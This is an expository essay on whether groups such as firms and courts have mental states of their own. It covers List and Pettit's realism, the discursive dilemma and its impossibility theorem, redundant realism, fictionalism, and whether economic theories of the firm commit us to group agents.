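# Do groups have mental states of their own? Explanatory indispensability against parsimony

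## What is the dispute over group mental states about?

Read literally, the ordinary sentence "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system" ascribes an intention to a company. Philosophers disagree about whether the company itself has that intention or only the people who work there do. Some hold that certain companies, courts and states have beliefs and intentions of their own. Others hold that everything such bodies do can be explained by the beliefs and intentions of employees, judges and officials, together with the contracts, minutes and rules they use. The question belongs to social ontology, the branch of philosophy concerned with what the social world consists of, and draws heavily on the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of science.

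The Microsoft sentence comes from *Against Group Cognitive States*, by the sceptic Robert Rupert. Rupert grants that English speakers use such sentences easily and often, but treats this as only a starting point, since how people talk cannot settle what exists. The most discussed defence of the opposite view is the book *Group Agency* (2011), by Christian List and Philip Pettit.

A *group state* is a belief, intention or other mental or cognitive state that a group has as a single entity, not merely through its members. A *member-level explanation* refers only to the members' mental states, their interactions, and the rules and physical objects they use. The dispute is over whether we still need group states once we have member-level explanations.

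### Minds defined by what they do

The idea that a company could have a belief sounds less strange under functionalism, which defines a belief by what produces it, how it combines with other states, and what behaviour it leads to, without reference to neurons. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, uses functionalism to define an agent as a system that has states depicting how its surroundings are (beliefs, in a thin sense), has states depicting how they should be (desires, in an equally thin sense), and can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those desires in line with those beliefs. Humans, bats and some robots meet this definition. The shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket at one moment do not, because nothing organises them. List holds that a firm or a court can meet it if its members have organised it suitably.

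List concedes that even a thermostat might qualify as an agent, with a "belief" about the present temperature and a "desire" for another. But he says we gain little by treating it as one, because a plain mechanical explanation is available. Critics of group minds say much the same about Microsoft, whose behavior they think can be explained in terms of its members.

Rupert prefers to ask whether groups have cognitive states, the states that cognitive science studies. As a first pass, he defines these as states whose properties contribute distinctively to causing intelligent behaviour. He thinks it somewhat plausible that wherever there are mental states there is cognition. If so, a group with no cognitive states has no mental states either.

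### Dependence without translation

List and Pettit and their critics agree that a company's intentions depend on people. This dependence is usually called *supervenience*, which means that there can be no difference at the group level without some difference at the member level. If a committee of three decides by majority vote, its members can vote in eight different patterns, and anyone who knows the pattern knows the decision. But four of the eight patterns produce a yes, so someone who knows only that the committee approved cannot work out who voted how. The same higher-level state can obtain through many lower-level arrangements, which philosophers call *multiple realisability*. The arrangement that makes the state obtain on a given occasion is its *realiser*.

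Reduction is a stronger relation than supervenience. It requires that a statement about the members can replace a statement about the group without loss. For example, "at least two members voted yes, under a rule that the majority decides" can replace "the committee approved". So the committee's decision supervenes on the votes and has several possible realisers, but it still reduces. A realist who thinks group states are more than shorthand needs a further reason to believe that such a restatement fails, or at least that nobody could produce it in practice.

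List and Pettit believe they have one in the discursive dilemma, a result showing that when members vote on connected questions, the majority views can be inconsistent even if each member's views are consistent. Raimo Tuomela, himself a theorist of group agents, reviewed their book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews and objected that they do not say whether the dependence they describe is conceptual, epistemic or ontological. Tuomela also reads their case for the autonomy of groups as resting mainly on how hard it is to derive group-level facts from individual-level ones. If that reading is right, an obvious reply is that a derivation can be hard for an investigator even if there is nothing extra in the group.

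### Existence, action, cognition and consciousness

Arguments about group minds often run together four questions that can have different answers.

Whether groups have mental states is a separate question from whether groups exist. A person can accept that a crowd exists, that it has a size and a density, and that its density caused a barrier to collapse, without thinking that the crowd has any beliefs. Rupert's scepticism is limited in this way. He says he has not tried to show that the noncognitive states of groups have no causal effects.

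Whether groups act is a separate question, and "act" has a weak and a strong sense. Two people who carry a piano downstairs together need intentions directed at the shared task. List calls this weak sense joint agency and points out that the intentions can all belong to the two individuals. Group agency, the strong sense, requires a single centre of belief and desire that belongs to the group as a whole. Evidence that people cooperate, or even that they think in terms of "we", is therefore not yet evidence of a group agent.

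The dispute is about cognition, specifically whether a group, taken as one thing, has states that function as beliefs and intentions do. Even if groups have such states, it remains open whether they are conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be one. List separates awareness from experience. He holds that the FBI can literally be aware of a fact in an investigation, in that it holds an explicit belief which it can access and report. But he argues tentatively that group agents lack experience, the felt quality of pain or of seeing red. His argument relies on integrated information theory, a contested theory that ties consciousness to the way a physical system integrates information. Eric Schwitzgebel, by contrast, has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Lay opinion tends to agree with List, at least in some places. He cites a study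 by Knobe and Prinz in which participants were much readier to ascribe intentions to groups than conscious feelings, and a later one by Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian which suggests that the reluctance to ascribe feelings varies with culture.

Both camps set consciousness aside when they argue about group mental states. List can do so because the functional definition of an agent does not mention it. Rupert gives three reasons. First, a tradition going back at least to Descartes treats conscious experience as essential to the mental. Little work has shown that a group could have experiences, so a sceptic who started from that tradition would win too easily, and nobody would learn anything. Second, many philosophers who extend the mind beyond the skull take a deflationary view of felt qualities, so it would be unfair to argue against them that groups lack such qualities. Third, Rupert thinks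 that naturalists, who want philosophy to answer to the sciences, should regard cognitive science as the proper successor to everyday talk about minds.

### The positions

On List and Pettit's view, which they call *non-redundant realism*, group agents exist and facts about them cannot readily be restated as facts about individuals. The word "readily" matters because List and Pettit also accept methodological individualism, the doctrine that explanations of the social world should be given essentially in terms of individuals and their properties. Tuomela takes the tension between these commitments to be the main philosophical interest of their book. He notes that their individualism is permissive, forbidding little except a mysterious ingredient over and above the members. It does rule out what they call the animation theory, on which some transcendent force turns a collection of people into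 one agent. Pettit traces that theory to the influence of Hegel.

*Redundant realism* accepts that group agents exist but holds that everything about them can be described by talking about individuals. Leo Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, reports that List and Pettit apply the label to the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, for whom a multitude becomes one agent by authorising some person or assembly to speak and act for it. To say what the state wills is then to say what its authorised spokesman wills. The label was meant as a criticism, but *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) defends the position. The paper accepts List and Pettit's point that a group must often believe what few of its members personally believe, but denies that this makes the group's belief irreducible. The belief may consist in some weaker attitude that the members hold towards the same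 proposition. Suppose that every director privately doubts a merger will pay, and all agree to let "the merger will pay" stand as the board's view. The board's belief can then be restated as facts about what the directors have agreed to.

*Fictionalism* is the view that talk of group mental states is useful but not literally true. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Lars Moen (2023) borrows Pettit's list of the uses such a fiction might have. It can be a figure of speech, and the nineteenth-century legal philosopher John Austin understood it this way, as a device for brevity. Anthony Quinton wrote in the 1970s that ascriptions of mental states to groups are plainly metaphorical, an indirect way of ascribing those states to the members. The fiction can also have a practical use, lending weight and legitimacy to whoever represents the group. Finally, it can be useful in theories. Scholars of international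 relations model countries as agents with beliefs about one another's defence budgets, usually without supposing that countries really are agents.

Hobbes is also on this list, as a believer in the practical fiction, although List and Pettit had earlier classed the same tradition as a kind of realism. There is some basis for both classifications, because a redundant realist and a fictionalist can agree on every fact about the sovereign and the subjects and differ only over whether those facts make "the state wills it" literally true.

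*Eliminativism* holds that an account of what exists should not include group mental states. Rupert tentatively defends a version of it. Moen defended another in *Eliminating Group Agency* (2021), arguing that treating a group as an agent hides the strategic voting by which members gain control of it. Moen defended fictionalism in the next paper, but the two positions are compatible, since a person can deny that group minds exist and still speak of them for convenience.

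Rupert allows that the Microsoft sentence may be true. He compares it to the statistic, roughly true at the time of the 2000 census, that the average American family consists of 3.14 persons. No family has 3.14 members, but the statistic is true because of facts about a large number of ordinary families. The Microsoft sentence, if it is true, may likewise be true because of facts about a large number of employees. Rupert therefore disagrees with the fictionalists about language, but not about what exists. His view is close to one that Stoutland (2008) finds among philosophers with an individualist bent, which grants that social agents have intentions but defines these in terms of the members' own. Other philosophers in this group deny that there are social agents at all.

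### Earning a place in the explanation

These positions draw on two patterns of argument that are much older than the debate about groups. An *indispensability argument* starts from the premises that the best explanation of some phenomenon requires a certain thing, and that people should accept, at least provisionally, whatever their best explanations require. It follows that they should accept that the thing exists. *Ockham's razor*, or the principle of parsimony, is the rule that, other things equal, nobody should posit more than the explanation needs.

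Astronomy has an example of each. In the 1840s Urbain Le Verrier inferred an unseen planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and observers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. He later inferred another planet, Vulcan, from an anomaly in the orbit of Mercury. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the anomaly without Vulcan, so astronomers no longer needed to posit the planet.

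List and Pettit think that group agents are real, like Neptune, and Rupert thinks that they are not, like Vulcan. But they agree on how to decide. Rupert's guiding principle is that if a group has mental states, those states must do causal-explanatory work. Moen adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's rule that we should credit a system with no more of a mind than we need to make sense of what it does, and observes that List and Pettit accept it too. List and Pettit also criticise other theorists of collective action for ascribing agency too freely. Both sides hold their conclusions provisionally. List claims only that we should accept the best social science's commitment to group agents until something defeats it, and Rupert calls the question empirical and allows that new data could change the answer.

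Not everyone who believes in group agents argues this way. Tuomela grounds them in the members' collective acceptance of goals and norms, and Townsend suggests that a group's standing as a person may depend partly on recognition by outsiders. Parsimony is a weaker objection to views like these, because they do not rest on explanatory need.

Those who accept the test mean different things by "work". For List, group agents do work if the best theories of some field refer to them, as the economic theory of the firm does. Rupert requires a group's state to help cause particular events, such as the hiring of a new employee, and to contribute something that the mental states of individuals have not already covered. Moen asks whether an explanation in terms of individual agents is available at all. Suppose an economist correctly predicts a firm's prices by treating it as a single profit-maximiser,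 knowing nothing about anyone who works there, while a historian with access to the firm's files traces each price to the people who proposed and approved it. The firm's aims have done explanatory work by List's standard but not by Rupert's, even though the economist and the historian need not disagree about anything that happened inside the firm.

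## Why can a group's judgments not be read off its members' judgments one by one?

The simplest way to restate a group's belief as a fact about its members is to say that the group believes whatever most of them believe. This works when a committee has one question to decide, but it fails when the committee has several connected questions. List and Pettit's case for non-redundant realism starts from this failure.

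### The discursive dilemma

Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts where several judges sit together. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) uses their example of a three-judge court hearing a breach-of-contract claim. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (*p*) and the defendant's conduct breached it (*q*). Judge A accepts both *p* and *q*. Judge B accepts that there was a valid contract but sees no breach. Judge C thinks that there was no valid contract, but that the defendant's conduct would have breached it if it had been valid.

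| | *p* (contract) | *q* (breach) | *p* and *q* (liable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent. But if the court adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. This happens because A and B form the majority for *p* while A and C form the majority for *q*, and only A belongs to both. Lawyers call this pattern the doctrinal paradox, and Pettit calls it the *discursive dilemma* because it can arise in any group that reasons together about connected matters.

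The mismatch can also be more extreme. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each favours the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable, and each doubts a different one of these conditions. So all three vote against the sacrifice, although for each condition, two of the three think it is met.

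The questions also don't have to come up at the same time. A political party might decide by majority vote in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. Those decisions bear on whether it should cut other spending when it considers that question in September, but a majority may still oppose the cuts.

### The impossibility theorem

Perhaps the fault lies with majority voting, and some better method would avoid the problem. List and Pettit proved that no method can if it meets three conditions. By a method they mean an *aggregation function*, which takes the set of propositions that each member accepts and returns one set for the group. The conditions are:

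- *Universal domain.* The function must give a result for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided that each member's own set is rational.
- *Anonymity.* If members swap their sets of judgments with one another, the result stays the same, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- *Systematicity.* The group's verdict on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and depends on this in the same way for every proposition. If exactly the same people accept two propositions, the group must accept both or neither.

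The group's judgments must also be rational. They must be *complete*, so that for every proposition at issue the group accepts either it or its negation, and *consistent*, so that it never accepts both. They must also be *deductively closed*, so that the group accepts any proposition at issue that follows from what it accepts. The theorem is that no aggregation function satisfies all of these requirements if the group has at least two members and the propositions at issue include *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" and the negation of "*p* and *q*".

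The three judges are enough to show why. Universal domain requires the function to give a result for the judgments in the table. There, *p* has two supporters (A and B), *q* has two (A and C), and "not both *p* and *q*" has two (B and C). The pairs differ, but under anonymity only the number of supporters can matter. Systematicity then requires the same verdict on each proposition, since each has the same number of supporters. The court must therefore accept all three propositions or none.

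Suppose the court accepts *p*, *q*, and "not both *p* and *q*". It must then accept "*p* and *q*" by deductive closure, which contradicts the third proposition, so its judgments are inconsistent. Suppose instead that it accepts none of the three. Since it has not accepted "not both *p* and *q*", it must accept "*p* and *q*" by completeness. It must then accept *p* by deductive closure, which contradicts the supposition that it accepts none of them.

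The argument does not depend on two out of three being a majority, so it also applies to unanimity rules, two-thirds rules and even rule by the minority. In his general proof, List extends it to larger groups with an odd number of members by adding people in pairs, one who accepts both *p* and *q* and one who rejects both, which keeps the support for the three propositions equal. For an even number, he arranges the judgments so that "*p* and *q*" and its negation have the same number of supporters. A function that must treat the two alike then accepts both or neither.

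The theorem covers only yes-or-no judgments, and List and Pettit set degrees of confidence aside. If the judges reported probabilities, the court could average them proposition by proposition and never become incoherent, though it would still have to convert the averages into an order to pay or not to pay. The difficulty also arises only when the questions are connected. A group that had to decide only *p* and *q*, and no proposition that depended on both, could vote on each without becoming inconsistent. Dietrich and List (2009), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, identified the sets of propositions that a group can decide one by one while also respecting demands such as anonymity or the absence of individual vetoes.

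### Ways out

A group that wants rational judgments has to give up one of the conditions, at least some of the time.

A group may avoid these troublesome combinations if its members' views converge. The members need not agree completely, as long as they could stand in a line such that, for every proposition, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. If their number is odd, the person in the middle then sides with the majority on every question, so the majority's views are as consistent as that person's. The three judges cannot form such a line, because a judge who disagrees with both others on a proposition must stand at an end. C alone rejects *p*, B alone rejects *q*, and A alone accepts liability, so all three would need an end, and a line has only two.

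Giving up anonymity means letting some members' judgments count for more than others'. The group can appoint one member to decide everything, or let a chair decide whenever the majority judgments conflict. This keeps the group's judgments consistent, but it does not help a non-redundant realist. Moen points out in *Redundant Group Agency* that the attitudes of a group governed by a dictator are just the dictator's.

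A group can give up completeness and accept only propositions with very wide support. If there are *k* questions and each accepted proposition needs the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members, the group's judgments cannot conflict. With three questions, the threshold is more than two-thirds. Fewer than a third of the members then dissent from each accepted proposition, so at least one member dissents from none of them. That member's judgments are consistent, so the group's are too. The drawback is that the group often has no view. The three judges would have to be unanimous, and they are not unanimous on any question, so the court could not decide the case.

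The remaining methods give up systematicity by treating some propositions differently from others. Under *premise-based voting*, the court votes on whether there was a contract and whether there was a breach, and then draws the conclusion without voting on it. It accepts both *p* and *q* and finds the defendant liable, although two of its three judges think otherwise. Using the same method, the employees would buy their guard even though every one of them opposes it. The method works only if the members can agree on which propositions are the premises. List and Pettit concede that the propositions themselves don't settle this, since one person may treat as a premise what another treats as a conclusion.

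Under *conclusion-based voting*, the court votes only on liability and finds for the defendant by two to one. To be consistent, it must reject either *p* or *q*, but the vote does not determine which. If the court stops there, it has reached a decision without settling its reasons. Moen infers that premise-based voting supports the idea of group agency more firmly, because we expect an agent to have beliefs about the grounds of its decision.

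Pettit's preferred method, the *straw-vote procedure*, leaves more to the members' judgment. They first vote provisionally on every question. Someone then tells them the results and points out any inconsistency. They consider ways of removing it, including revising an earlier decision, and vote on which to adopt. The judges would learn that their court was about to affirm a contract and a breach but deny liability, and they could remove the inconsistency by changing any one of the three verdicts.

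The feedback alone does not resolve the case. Accepting liability would give the court exactly A's views, withdrawing the finding of breach would give it B's, and withdrawing the finding of a contract would give it C's. If each judge votes for the repair that matches their own views, the vote is a three-way tie. Pairwise votes may not help either. Suppose A's second choice is to withdraw the finding of breach, B's is to withdraw the finding of a contract, and C's is to accept liability. Then a majority prefers accepting liability to withdrawing the finding of breach, a majority prefers withdrawing the finding of breach to withdrawing the finding of a contract, and a majority prefers withdrawing the finding of a contract to accepting liability. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, notes that such cycles, familiar since Condorcet, can defeat a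 straw vote whenever there are three or more options.

So at least one judge has to vote against their own opinion of the case. The judges might ask which set of findings the court can best defend, given its earlier rulings. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen describes members who deliberate this way as adopting the organisation's rational point of view in place of their own. Pettit holds that a group is itself reasoning when its members revise its judgments to keep them coherent. Moen replies that members may instead use their votes to steer the outcome.

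### Whole sets of judgments

List and Pettit (2006), in *Group agency and supervenience*, conclude that if a group is to be rational, its judgment on a proposition cannot in general be a function of the members' judgments on that proposition alone. It has to be a function of their whole sets of judgments, across many propositions. They call this dependence of the group on its members "setwise" rather than "proposition-wise" supervenience.

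Suppose that C comes to agree with B that there was a contract but no breach. A still thinks the defendant is liable, and B and C still think the defendant is not. But two judges now deny that there was a breach, so under premise-based voting the court finds for the defendant, whereas before it found the defendant liable. Someone who knew only what each judge thought about liability therefore could not work out what the court thought about it.

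List and Pettit hold that group agency is not mysterious, because a group's judgments still depend entirely on those of its members. But the group's judgment on a matter can differ from what the members think about it. In *Group Agency* they go further, arguing that we must ascribe attitudes to such a group to make sense of its behaviour, and that group agents are "autonomous realities" because these attitudes do not translate easily into attitudes of individuals.

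### Is a setwise rule a reduction?

The problem with this last step is that a setwise rule still derives the group's attitudes from the members'. Instead of "the court holds the defendant liable", one can say that at least two judges accept that there was a contract, at least two accept that there was a breach, and the judges follow the practice of drawing the conclusion from the majority's findings. This is longer than "most of the judges think the defendant is liable", but it is just as much about individuals, since it mentions only the judges, what they accept, and a procedure they use.

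The discursive dilemma does refute the view that ascribing a belief to a group merely summarises what most members believe. Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, explains why this matters to Pettit. If the group's attitudes were only a summary, counting the group as a thinker alongside its members would count the same attitudes twice. But even if they are not a summary, what individual members do might fully explain the group's rationality. Roth therefore thinks that the dilemma has to be combined with a separate argument that group minds are indispensable.

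Roth suggests that Pettit may have in mind practical rather than explanatory indispensability. People who want to achieve something together cannot do so on the basis of contradictory findings, so from their own point of view they have to impose consistency on the group. This need does not depend on the success of any social-scientific theory. But it is a need that members face when they deliberate, so it is first a fact about them, and Roth says that Pettit would then have to explain why it is rational for each member to take part.

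List and Pettit could appeal to the word "readily" and say that the restatement exists in principle but nobody could use it. For premise-based voting, this is hard to believe. Each judge can take any of four positions on *p* and *q*, so three judges can produce 64 combinations. The court finds the defendant liable in 16 of these, and in six of those 16 only one judge personally agrees with the finding. With nine judges there are 262,144 combinations, of which 65,536 lead to liability. A list of them would be useless, but it is also unnecessary, because the same one-sentence rule covers every case.

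The straw-vote procedure is a better case for List and Pettit. The judges' final decision may depend on who spoke first, how persuasive they were, and what the court had said ten years earlier. Two courts whose judges started with identical opinions might reach different verdicts, so the verdict is not a function of the initial opinions alone. A restatement would have to follow the whole discussion. It would still consist of judges' beliefs about the case, one another's votes and the court's record, but this time it would be long, and an observer might never be able to complete it.

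Flanagan is unpersuaded even by the straw vote. List and Pettit officially treat it as something other than a rule, but he points out that listing the possible repairs, voting on them and adopting the winner is simply another rule, applied at a second stage. *Can Groups Be Agents?* (Kang 2015) poses a dilemma for List and Pettit. Either a group's attitudes are not a function of individual attitudes at all, or, when they are, the function does not produce attitudes that the group holds as an agent.

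### Does the group have to be rational?

Flanagan instead takes the theorem to show that the group intentions people ordinarily identify cannot all be both rational and fixed by a rule. List and Pettit keep the rationality and give up the rule, which Flanagan argues is the wrong choice. A person can tell others what they intend without anyone examining their brain, but a group cannot speak for itself, because some individual always has to speak for it. He argues that the only way to identify a group's intention is therefore to know what its members think and the rule that turns their attitudes into the group's. If he is right, every identifiable group intention follows a rule, but some of these intentions are not rational.

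Flanagan overstates how much outsiders need to know. Anyone can learn what a court decided by reading its published judgment, without knowing how the judges voted or under what rule. But the document counts as the court's judgment only because some rule connects it to the judges. The claim therefore explains what makes an attitude the group's better than it explains how people find out about it.

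Flanagan also has evidence that people ascribe decisions to groups even when the groups' reasons are incoherent. In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949), five of the nine justices of the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let residents of Washington, D.C. bring certain suits in federal court. Three of the five relied on one constitutional argument and two on another, but a majority of the Court rejected each argument. Justice Felix Frankfurter complained in dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". Lawyers nonetheless treat the result as the Court's decision. Flanagan concludes that group intentions have to meet only a thin standard of rationality, such as not preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.

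*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* applies this idea to Supreme Court precedents. In many of the Court's discursive dilemmas, a majority agrees on a general rationale for the decision but splits over the premises that support it, so that each premise has only minority support. The paper compares how much weight later courts give to the rationale and to the premises. Equal weight would suggest that judges credit the Court with a complete line of reasoning of its own, while greater weight for the rationale would suggest that they are counting how many justices endorsed each. The paper reports no discontinuity between the attitudes of the group and those of its members, and cites a consensus among legal scholars that dilemma cases make confusing precedents.

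That is evidence against the idea that real groups in a dilemma generally behave as a single rational agent would. It is weaker evidence against List and Pettit's claim about suitably organised groups, because the Supreme Court decides cases by counting votes on the outcome and does not vote again to reconcile its reasons. A court that used premise-based voting might leave clearer precedents.

Townsend questions whether inconsistent majorities are irrational. He imagines a television station asking three viewers about its evening schedule. A majority wants Olympic diving to replace one of two programmes, but another majority wants to keep the first programme, and a third wants to keep the second. The station may have a problem, but the viewers haven't contradicted themselves, since a different pair of them makes up each majority. Calling the court irrational for the same pattern seems to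 assume that it is already a single thinker, which the dilemma was supposed to help establish.

The natural reply is that the court, unlike the viewers, has to act on its findings, and it cannot both award damages and refuse them. Townsend accepts that this explains the pressure towards consistency without presupposing a group mind. The judges share the aim of deciding cases by law, and each has a personal reason to prevent findings that would frustrate that aim. He thinks the circularity returns when the group has to respond by adopting a procedure, because only an existing agent seems able to do that. But the judges can adopt a procedure by each agreeing to follow it. This removes the circularity, but it leaves the court's consistency explained entirely by what individual judges want and do.

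### Attitudes weaker than belief

Kurt Sylvan's *How to Be a Redundant Realist* challenges an inference by List and Pettit. On his reading, they observe that a group agent must often believe what few of its members personally believe, and that its belief in one proposition must often depend on the members' attitudes to other propositions. They infer that facts about the group are not readily reducible to facts about individuals, and that the dependence is so holistic that one cannot predict facts about the group from facts about its members.

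Sylvan objects that the observation about other propositions is ambiguous, and that on its only true reading it has no bearing on reducibility. It helps to distinguish what causes a belief from what the belief consists in. Believing that the pavement is wet may cause a person to believe that it rained, but the belief that it rained does not consist in a belief about the pavement. Similarly, the judges' opinions about contract and breach may lead the court to its view on liability without constituting that view.

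The remaining observation is that groups can believe what few of their members believe. Sylvan answers that the group's belief may consist in some weaker attitude of the members, and he illustrates this with a toy theory. The usual candidate is acceptance, which means treating a proposition as given for some purpose. A defence lawyer can accept a client's innocence in court while privately doubting it. After a premise-based vote, B and C still do not believe that the defendant is liable, but they accept it when they help to draft the judgment and fix the damages. All three judges accept it, and on the toy theory the court's belief consists in their acceptance. Sylvan notes that such theories are popular in the literature on joint belief, that List and Pettit never discuss them, and that they explain why a group can believe what few members do.

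If the toy theory is right, the court's view on liability matches the judges' attitudes to liability, one proposition at a time. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which concerns functions defined for every combination of individual judgments, including those in the table. Once the judges accept the outcome of their procedure, they all accept the same consistent set of findings, so they have no disagreements left to reconcile.

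Sylvan says that List and Pettit's claim about prediction is either false or uncontroversial. In the premise-based court, someone who knows all the judges' opinions and the procedure can predict the verdict with certainty. Someone who knows only their opinions about liability cannot, but no informed individualist has claimed otherwise.

List and Pettit replied in the same journal symposium. As Kang summarises the reply, group beliefs can form in various ways, and the members accept a belief only after it has formed. So even if the members' acceptance is essential to a group belief, the belief is not readily reducible to patterns of acceptance. Kang finds this defence adequate.

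The reply identifies a real weakness in the toy theory but does little to help non-redundant realism. Suppose that a clerk has counted the votes on contract and breach but the judges have not yet heard the result. If the court already believes that the defendant is liable, its belief cannot consist in the judges' acceptance of that conclusion, and List and Pettit are right about the order of events. But then the belief seems to consist in the votes together with the rule for combining them, which is another restatement in terms of individuals. If the court has no such belief until the judges hear and accept the result, the toy theory survives. The theory can also allow that groups reach beliefs in different ways, since it is about what a belief consists in, however the group reached it.

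A more serious difficulty for Sylvan concerns what the judges accept. If B accepts liability only "as the view of the court", we cannot describe B's attitude without mentioning the view it was meant to explain. A redundant realist has to describe the attitude without that phrase, for instance as B's readiness to sign the order for damages and to rely on the finding in later cases, provided that A and C do the same.

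## Do the social sciences need group agents to explain what they study?

Roth thinks the discursive dilemma needs a separate indispensability argument, and List offers one that starts from what social scientists already do. Economists describe firms as pursuing profit based on what they know about their markets, and List thinks we should take such descriptions literally unless we find a reason not to.

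### From theories to group agents

List's argument has four steps:

1. Our best theories of certain social phenomena, such as the behaviour of firms in markets, attribute beliefs and desires to collectives. They often do so by representing the collective as an agent in the sense used in decision theory and game theory.
2. These theories are therefore *ontologically committed* to group agents, which means that they can be true only if group agents exist.
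3. We should accept, at least defeasibly, whatever our best theories in a field are committed to. ("Defeasibly" means until some further evidence or argument gives us a reason to stop.)
4. So we should accept, at least defeasibly, that group agents exist.

List regards the opening claim as an empirical one about the state of social science. He takes his test for what a theory is committed to from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. We restate the theory in logical notation and see what must exist for the restatement to be true. For example, "Some firm wants a higher profit" is true only if something exists that is a firm and wants a higher profit. The third step expresses the view, which List thinks many working scientists share, that the best guide to what exists in a field is its best theory.

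List modelled the argument on one about individual people. Our best theories of human behaviour attribute beliefs and desires to humans, so we should accept that humans have them. Anyone who rejects the argument for firms has to point to a relevant difference between firms and people, or give up this reason for believing in human agency.

List calls this an indispensability argument, but the claim that the theories need group agents is not among its steps. He makes that stronger claim in *Group agency and social ontology*, a summary of his work with Pettit, where he writes that good social-scientific method often requires us to ascribe intentional states to groups. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) presents his view as the claim that social scientists could not otherwise make sense of what firms, courts and states do.

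The argument depends on the stronger claim. Himmelreich explains in *Existence, Really?* that Quine's test lets us paraphrase away any part of a theory that we can do without. People who use census statistics therefore don't have to believe that a family of 3.14 persons exists. Likewise, if economists could replace every statement about what a firm wants with statements about managers, shareholders and contracts without losing anything that matters, their theories would not commit them to group agents.

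### Two theories of the firm

List's example of a successful theory that refers to group agents is the theory of the firm. Economists use that name for more than one theory, and the theories differ on whether to treat the firm as a group agent.

In textbook economics, a firm is a single agent that chooses how much to produce to maximize its profit. Suppose a firm is the only seller of some product, each unit costs $20 to make, and the firm can sell *Q* units a day at a price of 100 − *Q* dollars. Its daily profit is (100 − *Q*)*Q* − 20*Q*, which is greatest when *Q* is 40. So the firm charges $60 and earns $1,600 a day. A $10 tax on each unit would lower the most profitable output to 35 and raise the price to $65. The economist can predict this without knowing who works at the firm or what any of them want. The same calculation applies to a family business and a listed company, as long as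 they face the same costs and customers.

The rival version treats the firm as a web of contracts among people with different aims. Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who made this view famous in 1976, called the firm a legal fiction that links contracts among managers, workers, lenders and shareholders. They compared a firm's behaviour to a market's and warned against thinking of either as a person. List and Pettit hold that firms, unlike markets, are group agents.

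Suppose the manager who sets the price gets a bonus in proportion to sales revenue. Revenue is (100 − *Q*)*Q*, which is greatest when *Q* is 50, so the manager charges $50. The firm then earns $1,500 a day, $100 less than it could. If the bonus depends on revenue before tax, the manager also leaves the price at $50 when the tax is introduced, whereas a profit-maximising firm would raise it. The bonus contract explains both facts. The web-of-contracts model can also explain why shareholders pay auditors to check on managers, or pay managers partly in shares. These practices are puzzling if the firm is a single agent with a single aim, because such an agent would not need to monitor itself or give itself incentives.

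A realist can reply that this firm is still an agent, but one that wants revenue instead of profit. An outsider might discover this from its prices alone, but would have to look at the manager's contract to learn why the firm wants revenue or when it will stop wanting it.

The web-of-contracts model can also produce the textbook result. A manager whose bonus is a share of the profit will charge $60 and raise the price to $65 after the tax. So the contracts explain why a firm does or doesn't behave like a profit-maximiser. But an economist who used only this model would need to know the contracts and aims inside each firm, and would need a separate explanation for each one. The textbook model describes what well-run firms have in common, and it may be the only usable model for studying a tax on a whole industry.

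This partly supports List. He claims only that the best theories of *certain* phenomena refer to group agents, and the effect of a tax on prices may be one of them. But economists do not agree that the firm is an agent, and some still debate what a firm is. Chassagnon (2013) argues that this debate would benefit from asking what organisations in general are, including armies, universities and drug cartels.

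Roth notes that List and Pettit, in their 2011 book, seem to assume an established theory that treats firms as agents but do not cite one. Instead, they mention practical benefits of seeing a firm as an agent, such as being able to resent it, protest against it or threaten it. He adds that a theory can support such a counterintuitive conclusion only if it is clearly better than its rivals, and social science offers plenty of individualist rivals. An argument that starts from social science is therefore weaker than one that starts from a physical theory with no serious competitor.

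### Models that nobody believes

Even if the best theory of some phenomenon refers to group agents, the people who use it may not believe that such agents exist. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists can assume that firms maximise profit even though no manager does the calculations. He compared this to predicting an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that the player works out the angles mathematically. On this view, a successful prediction does not show that the assumptions behind it are true. Moen notes that international relations scholars who model countries as agents usually have the same attitude.

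Scientists can often tell that an assumption is only an idealisation because replacing it with a more realistic one improves their predictions. A physicist who calculates the speed of a sledge on frictionless ice knows that including friction will improve the prediction. Replacing "the firm wants profit" with the terms of the manager's bonus can also improve a prediction, which suggests that the profit-seeking firm is an idealisation too.

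But an idealised description can still be about something real. Economists exaggerate when they model a shopper as perfectly consistent, but it doesn't follow that the shopper has no desires. List remarks that corporations often fit the economists' model of rational self-interest better than most human beings do. So the sceptic has to show that the firm's attitudes are themselves part of the idealisation, not just their consistency.

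Macroeconomics presents a harder case for List. Economists often model all the consumers in a country as one "representative" consumer with a single set of preferences. If such a model belongs to the best theory of its field, List's argument seems to imply that the country's consumers are a group agent. Yet List himself uses a collection of shoppers as an example of people who do not form an agent. Pettit likewise accepts that talk of what the bond market or the electorate wants can be metaphorical.

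List has an answer, because he also says that we must open the "black box" of a collective and find the structures that allow it to function as an agent, which a firm has and the consumers lack. But then a theory's success is no longer enough to show that the group agents in it are real. We must also examine how the members make decisions together, and the sceptic thinks the whole explanation lies there.

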